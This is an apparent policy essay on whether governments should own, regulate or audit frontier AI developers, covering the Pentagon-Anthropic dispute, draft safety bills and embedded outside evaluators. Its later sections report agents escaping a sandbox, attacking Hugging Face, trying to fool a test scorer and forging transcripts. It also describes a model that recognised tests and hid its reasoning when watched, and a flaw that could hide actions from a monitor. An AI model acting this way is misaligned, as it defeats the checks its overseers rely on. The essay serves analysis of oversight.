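The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes small government stakes in AI developers as firmly as full nationalisation. It argues that a government that owns part of the industry has to choose which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to accept, and that companies then put their effort into pleasing politicians. R Street quotes the OECD as reporting that state-owned enterprises suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference", which blurs responsibility for their decisions.

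According to R Street, the Trump administration has already used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An administration with the same power over an AI developer could press it to change what its models tell people. R Street points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked coverage of the Iran war.

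But the commission owns no television stations, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, another of R Street's examples, owned no airlines. The board regulated airlines' routes and prices, and it shielded them from competition so thoroughly that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to reform it, decided that only abolishing it would help passengers. These cases show that officials with wide discretion over an industry can abuse that discretion, or end up serving the companies they regulate, whether or not the government holds shares.

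R Street would accept broad taxes and rules that apply generally, but it does not say which rule would have delayed the early release in the second section's worked example. It would probably also dislike a strong safety regulator, since it counts licensing and lengthy reviews among the harms of nationalisation. David Sacks, who has served as Trump's AI adviser, does dislike the idea. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported that Sacks compared Amodei's approach to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

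### Powers the government already has

The US government restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, although it owned no stake in either company and had no federal AI safety law to apply. Other laws and its position as a large customer already give it considerable power.

| Power | What the government can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Conditions on any model it buys | The company can refuse the contract |
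| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; answers to requests for information | Gives no clear power to stop a release |
| Export controls | A halt to supplying listed technology to foreigners without a licence | Concerns who receives a technology, not whether it is safe |

In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also lets the government require companies to fill its purchase orders first, but that power is better suited to speeding a company up than to slowing it down.

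Export controls worked faster. They led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June, the administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to switch a model off for everyone.

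OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 merely because the White House asked it to. A developer that wants government contracts, export licences and quick permits for data centres has good reasons to agree to such a request, even if no law requires it to.

Some analysts call this gradual growth of control through contracts, orders and rules "soft nationalization", though R Street uses the phrase for government stakes and profit-sharing. These analysts argue that the government wants control over specific matters, such as who can use a model, how well the company protects it from theft and what the armed forces may do with it. The government could vet a laboratory's staff, restrict its customers or limit its training runs, each of which would cost less than buying the company. Buying Anthropic at its November price would have cost about $1.3 trillion. Google's AI laboratory is so closely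 tied to the rest of Google that it would be hard to buy separately.

The financial and legal obstacles to state ownership seem to matter only while the government sees AI as an ordinary industry. If it came to believe that AI would decide the next war, it might find both the money and the legal argument. But ownership might add little by then, because developers might already need permission for every large training run and every foreign customer, and remain private mainly in that investors receive the profits.

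The one important difference left is that an owner can decide anything that laws and contracts leave open, which was central to Hart and colleagues' analysis. A government without ownership needs a legal basis for each new demand, and the company can challenge the demand in court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic made such a challenge in 2026. The Pentagon was already using Claude and wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

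Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude on his terms or declare the company a supply-chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to the armed forces and the second that it was unsafe for them to buy.

Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which bars contractors from using a supplier's products in their work for the Pentagon. The government normally reserves such measures for companies with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

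Anthropic sued in California and Washington in March. Later that month, the California judge temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither decision settled whether a government may use its purchasing power to make a developer drop its own safety limits.

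The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters elect the government, and Congress decides what the armed forces may do, whereas Anthropic's managers are unelected. A general also would not want a supplier to switch off a system in the middle of a war.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei explains why the word "lawful" may offer less protection than it seems to. An AI system could analyse widely available information on a huge scale and infer the most private details of every citizen's life. Lawmakers wrote today's civil liberties protections before this was possible, so a use can be legal simply because they never considered it.

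Whoever was right, the public learned about the disagreement because Anthropic was a separate company that could refuse, explain itself and sue. If the government had owned half of Anthropic and chosen its directors, the Pentagon could have looked for a more agreeable board. State-owned companies rarely sue their owners. This is the strongest argument against state ownership to come out of the dispute, and it applies even to a state that doesn't seek profit, since the government wanted Claude for military power.

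The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on private companies to resist. OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier within hours. One developer's refusal could therefore do little to limit what the armed forces did with AI in general, and only a law could do so.

### Control of AI by a few people

A government that misuses AI could do much more damage than the Pentagon dispute suggests. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the country running, and some of them may refuse. Amodei warns that AI could remove this protection, since a fully automated drone army could follow unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to reject. He adds that a seizure of power could happen quickly or in secret, before courts and legislatures could respond.

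State ownership would add to this danger because a government already commands the police and the armed forces. If it also controlled the most capable AI models, and nobody else had comparable ones, fewer independent people could notice or obstruct an abuse. R Street quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free speech organisation, who fears that a government could use a monopoly on advanced AI to distort the production of knowledge as well as to censor.

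Private ownership can also concentrate power. Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the share that carries a majority of its general votes. A company far ahead of its rivals could also threaten democracy, particularly if its leaders worked closely with a president.

One safeguard against a seizure of power is to keep several developers independent of each other and of the government. This conflicts with the best safety argument for a single public laboratory, which is that it would have no domestic rival to race. People may reasonably prefer one careful laboratory if they mainly fear an accident, or several that watch each other if they mainly fear a seizure of power.

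Amodei proposes that fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This safeguard would work whether the state owned AI developers or only regulated them. It would make it harder for one official to use the weapons against the constitution, provided that the official could not quietly replace the software.

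Another precaution is to separate the power to stop an AI model from the power to use it. A regulator that can only block a model cannot make it write propaganda or fly a drone. The regulator could still trade approval for favours, as could a president holding a golden share, so the law also has to limit the reasons for which the regulator can refuse approval.

### Rules for stopping a model

In the same June essay, Amodei proposed regulating the most capable AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He had favoured transparency in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and premature rules might have missed the important ones. By June he thought the evidence, especially the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find security weaknesses, justified binding rules.

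A qualified outside body would test each model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would have to protect developers from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. An airline regulator cannot ground a plane because of which candidate its manufacturer supported, and Amodei wants similar protection for AI developers.

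OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to release the model.

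Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Testing would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise. OpenAI is right that a new and overstretched agency might make poor decisions and delay useful products needlessly. But the plan gives developers a reason to be content with a weak agency. If Congress underfunded CAISI, it would in effect let developers release models untested.

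OpenAI also writes that no company should decide the pace of AI on its own. But under its plan, each developer would decide when to release its models, and the main consequence of ignoring CAISI would be public criticism.

Anthropic turned its own ideas into a draft bill, which Politico made public on 16 October. Its procedure had several steps, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*:

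1. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess each developer and its models.
2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" tells the department within 72 hours.
3. If the department agrees that the risk is imminent, it can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

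A judge protects well against political favouritism, and the limited list of dangers would prevent a president from suspending a model because of its opinions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would authorise the government to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

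Safety advocates were angrier. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would forbid every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Read literally, it would rule out another halt like the one in June.

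The word "imminent" would also cause trouble. In the second section's worked example, the expected loss is 200 times the draft's threshold, yet a developer's lawyers could argue that an accident with a 1% chance of happening isn't imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On 30 November, Amodei published a broader outline for legislation, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of development. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or outside bodies they license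 would carry out the tests.

The outline goes well beyond the October draft. It would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and regulators could hold back models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. The outline gives no values for these thresholds, which would largely determine how strict the law would be.

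| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | CAISI | Registered private evaluators | Agencies or licensed outside bodies |
| Who can stop a model? | The developer | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators |
| On what grounds? | The developer's own judgement | Imminent danger above a set level of harm | Unacceptable risk, or dangerous abilities without matching safety |
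| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them | Congress overrides some | States can generally go further |

The speed limit applies to models that help build their successors. Developers would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and the agency could extend the wait. Over the six generations of Claude that Häggström assumed, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, compared with twelve weeks under Anthropic's voluntary rule. This would meaningfully slow development, but it would help only if developers used the time to find and fix problems.

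### The owners' reply

Supporters of public ownership can answer that a regulator will arrive late, know only what the companies tell it and gradually adopt their point of view. These supporters can cite many examples from 2026.

Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by October. In June, Amodei thought policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. A regulator that tests models only before public release also starts too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the pre-release tests in OpenAI's plan would not have caught them in time. OpenAI's blueprint also proposes outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but only at intervals.

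The companies also know far more about their own work than any outsider does. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot confirm the delay Anthropic announced in November, because they never saw the original date for training its next model. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus. The writer believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day waiting period.

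Written reports may not close this gap. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a developer could easily satisfy a legal duty to report its risks without revealing much. He says Anthropic already produces one safety document for California's law but treats another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. He still supports compulsory risk reports if someone independent audits them and bad findings have consequences.

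Capture is a risk because two of the companies that need regulating wrote the plans in the table above. The plans aren't wrong for that reason, since these companies know their own models best, and Amodei's November outline would slow Anthropic down. But evaluators who depend on developers for their fees have a reason to please them, because they will want to be hired again even if no payment depends on a particular result.

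These objections are fair, but buying shares would not answer most of them. The government's shares in Intel give it no special right to information, and FHFA sometimes failed to make sure that Fannie Mae carried out its orders, despite having all of an owner's powers over the company. A law can give evaluators access to a developer's models and staff, and the right to report directly to the government, without the state owning any shares.

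An owner can act faster than a regulator, because it can order a delay on suspicion alone, while a regulator must usually show that the law's conditions are met. A cautious owner could use that speed to stop a dangerous model before anyone had proved it dangerous, but an owner that wanted the model for military use could deploy it just as quickly. The Pentagon dispute suggests that this is a realistic worry.

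### The test case

Present federal law does not require the developer to tell the government about the inconclusive cyber tests or the safety staff's request for a delay. CAISI may be testing the model, but only because the developer agreed. State laws require developers to publish some of their safety procedures and test results, but not to ask permission.

The chief executive therefore decides. OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra in September, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, so good behaviour in a test did not show how it would behave elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

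The administration could still ask for a limited launch or use export controls as it did in June. It would first have to find out about the dispute, probably from CAISI or from an employee willing to speak. Nothing would oblige it to act, and officials who wanted the model themselves might ask the company to hurry. If the release caused serious harm, a state attorney general could investigate and sue, as California's has done over the attack on Hugging Face.

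Under Amodei's November outline, the company would have assessed the model's risks before training it, and an agency or licensed tester would have examined its cyber abilities. An embedded evaluator could hear the safety staff's concerns without waiting for managers to pass them on. Regulators could then block the release, but they would have to decide whether a danger nobody can rule out is unacceptable.

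If regulators accepted only the risk that the public would choose in the worked example, a 1% chance of the accident would be four times their limit, and they would order the delay. They might also treat the model as having crossed a capability threshold until the company showed otherwise, as OpenAI has sometimes done under its own rules. A regulator that required proof of danger would let the company proceed. Congress could settle this in advance with one sentence saying whether the company must prove that the model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.

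Even a permissive regulator would leave part of the delay in place. If the model were much more capable than its predecessors, the company could release it to customers immediately but would have to wait at least 60 days before using it to build the next one. The safety staff had asked for a delay of about that length.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend the two-month delay and the company could refuse, but it would have to publish its reasons. A chief executive might find it embarrassing to explain a refusal to customers whose computers were at risk. Anthropic's October draft would help the safety staff less. An evaluator with inconclusive tests could hardly report an imminent danger, so the Commerce Department would have little evidence to take to the judge, and no other federal official could order the company to wait.

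## Who audits, and what they are able to see

In the test case, almost every overseer's power depended on hearing about the dispute in time. An overseer who believes the tests went well has little reason to use a veto. Supporters of public ownership complain that regulators know only what companies tell them, and opponents reply that a state shareholder often knows no more. Both sides need to explain how anyone outside management would find out what a model can do.

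An audit is the usual answer, but audits differ a great deal. Four tests help to tell a strong one from a weak one:

1. Appointment: who chooses the auditor, and who pays? An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be gentle.
2. Access: which models, records and employees can the auditor reach without asking permission each time?
3. Reporting: do the findings go to the managers, to someone above them or to the public, and who can cut them?
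4. Consequence: can a bad finding stop a decision, or only embarrass the people who made it?

The examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks do well on all four. The regulator employs them, the bank must open its books to them, and they report to an agency that can order the bank to change course. Anthropic has compared its arrangements for outside evaluators to this system, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), so it seems fair to hold the company to the comparison.

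### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

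Anthropic's staff can talk to the six much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto. The company can still require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

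This is a large improvement on the terms evaluators had accepted a few months earlier. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the summary. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators still work on similar terms. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, Infobae reported.

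METR depends less on the companies it assesses for money than most auditors do. It takes no payment for assessing risks, although it accepts access and free use of models from them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so it does not need any developer's money.

It does need their cooperation, since an evaluator can lose access to a developer as easily as a paid auditor can lose a client. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, said that the evaluators had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote disclosing that a company could have left the exercise silently at any time and that METR had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

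METR has criticised Anthropic all the same. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing, among other things, that there was little danger of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support this claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

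The audit found a weakness and probably improved a document, but it did not affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which customers had been using since February. METR's reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, came out on 20 October and 5 November. Audits at this pace arrive roughly two or three months after the claims they check, which is as long as the delay the safety staff want in the test case. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start before the tests are finished, which may be the main benefit of embedding them.

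### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, when it signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are much narrower and differ between groups.

Apollo has the most ambitious brief. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for evidence that models could covertly work against their developers and that OpenAI's safeguards would miss this behaviour, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own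 researchers.

| Auditor | Who chose it | What it can see | Who gets the findings | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiner, for comparison | The regulator | The bank's books and staff | The regulator | The regulator can issue orders |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what an employee can see | The public, with narrow redactions | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic; the public if Anthropic approves | No |
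| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and approved staff | The public, with redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and approved staff | The public, except on internal-only models | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | No |

The restrictions on conversation matter most in the test case, where the important information is that safety staff disagree with their managers. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried engineer without that approval therefore could not discuss the concern with Apollo without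 OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose report the station carried, that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But it can withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

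The auditors also vary in independence. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but Zvi Mowshowitz still thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. His larger complaint in thezvi is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which is the core of auditing as companies ordinarily understand it.

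OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. There is some support for that expectation, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results feed into release decisions, which would be more useful for the test case than anything in the present agreements.

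OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three now see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may hesitate to tell an assessor anything that a manager has not cleared.

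### The White House accord and two state laws

OpenAI presents the November agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

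The accord borrows the arrangement that listed companies use for their accounts, where an outside auditor reports to a committee of directors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory could pick a friendly auditor, show it very little and still claim to have complied. The committee would also consist of the company's own directors. OpenAI's charity already has a safety committee that can stop a release, so an auditor reporting straight to that committee would be a real addition. The same auditor might change nothing at a company whose directors defer to the chief executive.

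State legislatures can make audits compulsory, which addresses the risk that a developer will stop cooperating. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register may help keep unqualified firms out of the business, but registration alone does not give an auditor access to a developer. Annual audits work well for checking standing procedures, such as whether staff respond properly to alarms, but poorly for reviewing individual releases. A developer that launches a major model every two months would launch about six between audits, and customers would already be using most of them by the time the auditor examined the release decisions.

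### How fast the news travelled

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available measure of how quickly people who could act on a failure learn of it, because OpenAI later published a dated account. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The agents escaped through the server that supplied their software packages, a server they had also turned into a message board.

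| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use a flaw in the server to reach the internet | An internal team sees forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff on call trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents crash the server | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it |
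| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests; agents get out again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and the public a day later. It moved quickly once it understood what had happened. But its agents had first reached the internet without permission 55 days before OpenAI made the connection, and the June alert came two weeks before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

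The discovery was almost accidental. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the episode.

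No public account appears to show that any director, trustee or public body knew of the earlier escapes before the attack. OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during its response, which began after the damage. In early July, OpenAI's leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. It is unclear whether the foundation's Safety and Security Committee heard about the warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its own responsibility. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

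Reporting laws might not have helped much. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, and that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it.

A second set of incidents became public no faster. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them in an environment without a sandbox. Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, says the company disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, from evaluations dating back to April. The public therefore learned of them about three months after the earliest evaluation. The trustees' right to advance notice covers certain board actions,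 not badly configured tests.

Someone on OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in late May. An embedded outside evaluator with an employee's access, who read internal messages and talked informally with the right team, could have heard about it six weeks before the attack. That is less likely under the November terms, because the team would have to be on the approved list. Hearing about it might not have been enough, since the staff on call in June had the facts and still let the test run. An outsider might have made the same mistake, though someone with no test schedule to keep would have less reason to.

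### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack within days of disclosing it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days on its premises in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

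*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the access OpenAI gave to independent investigators. They could read about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' private reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200, some of which they already had. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. They were unusually open about their limits, which included being unable to search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

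OpenAI also defined the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the escapes in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. As a result, their report describes the agents' actions in detail but contains little about what OpenAI's managers did, which a trustee or an attorney general would also want to know.

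OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but they also said they had worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. Accident investigators with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong made this argument, proposing that the law require outside investigations of incidents above a certain severity, with the kind of access that investigators get after a plane crash.

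In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks later, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

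### Why a financial audit does not transfer directly

No standard defines a safe AI model the way accounting standards define how a company should record a sale. Two competent accountants with the same documents will usually agree, and if a company ignores them, investors know what the resulting unfavorable audit opinion means. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes standards for outside evaluation as still emerging.

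An auditor can usefully check whether evidence supports a claim without an agreed definition of acceptable risk, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's survey. In the test case, an auditor could certify that the cyber tests were inconclusive and that managers had reported them accurately. Whoever directs the company would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Cash does not change when an auditor counts it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real situations, recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then measure a rate of:

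*p*(1 − *r*)

If the model recognises half its tests, as Astra reportedly did, the true rate is twice the measured one, and at 95% recognition it is 20 times as high. To correct their result, the testers would need to know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises. This is hard to estimate if the model has learned to keep signs of recognition out of its written reasoning.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted these results. If o3 had never recognised a test before the training, it would have had to recognise about 97% of them afterwards for this to explain the whole improvement.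 That seems unlikely, so the training probably did help, but the scores don't establish by how much.

Auditors also rely on records, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked on falsifying theirs. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one an agent had run. Wijk and colleagues found this trick in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, but they might not have been able to detect a successful forgery.

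The three investigators had six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies from the agents doing the reading but could not rule them out.

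Auditing still has some value, but a trustee or minister will learn less from a signed audit of a model than from a signed audit of a balance sheet, and overseers will need people who can question the auditor.

### Overseers with a source of their own

Under most of the arrangements in the earlier sections, overseers depend on what management chooses to tell them. Anthropic's trustees get notice of some board decisions and whatever the company's leaders bring to them for advice. The managers of a state fund with a small, non-voting stake would get only what other shareholders get. Directors appointed by a public commission under the Sanders bill would read the same papers as the other directors. A golden share with the right clause would be much better, because it would entitle its holder to the test results and the safety staff's objections, but the company would still have designed and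 run the tests.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee falls somewhere in between. It can delay a release, so managers have a strong reason to answer its questions, but it apparently has no staff to help it decide what to ask.

A conservator has its own source of information because its employees can sit in on management's meetings. An inspectorate like the nuclear safety board also has one, and the board of experts in Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project would too. Amodei's November outline would give a regulator one through embedded evaluators and licensed testers, but under present federal law a regulator has to rely on companies' consent. These overseers have, or would have, a legal right to enter and inspect. That right is not enough by itself, since the housing agency missed costly mistakes at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac even though its staff sat in on meetings.

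For now, METR's team at Anthropic probably sees more of a leading developer than any trustee or public official does, but it has no power over the company, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Anthropic could let METR share what it sees with people who do have power by briefing the trustees and the board's safety committee before each major release. OpenAI could let Apollo brief Kolter's committee in the same way, without first clearing what Apollo's researchers had heard from staff. In the test case, someone who was not trying to meet the release date would then tell the people able to order a delay that the cyber tests were inconclusive.

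## Has public ownership made dangerous industries safer?

A briefing from METR or Apollo would help only if its recipients were willing to delay a risky release. Supporters of public ownership expect the state to be more willing than investors, because it answers to the people an accident could hurt. No government owns a leading American AI developer, so the evidence has to come from other industries, and on the whole it counts against this expectation.

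### Public and private operators under the same rules

In the United States, governments and companies run many of the same kinds of facilities under the same environmental laws. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared how often each broke two of those laws and what happened when they did.

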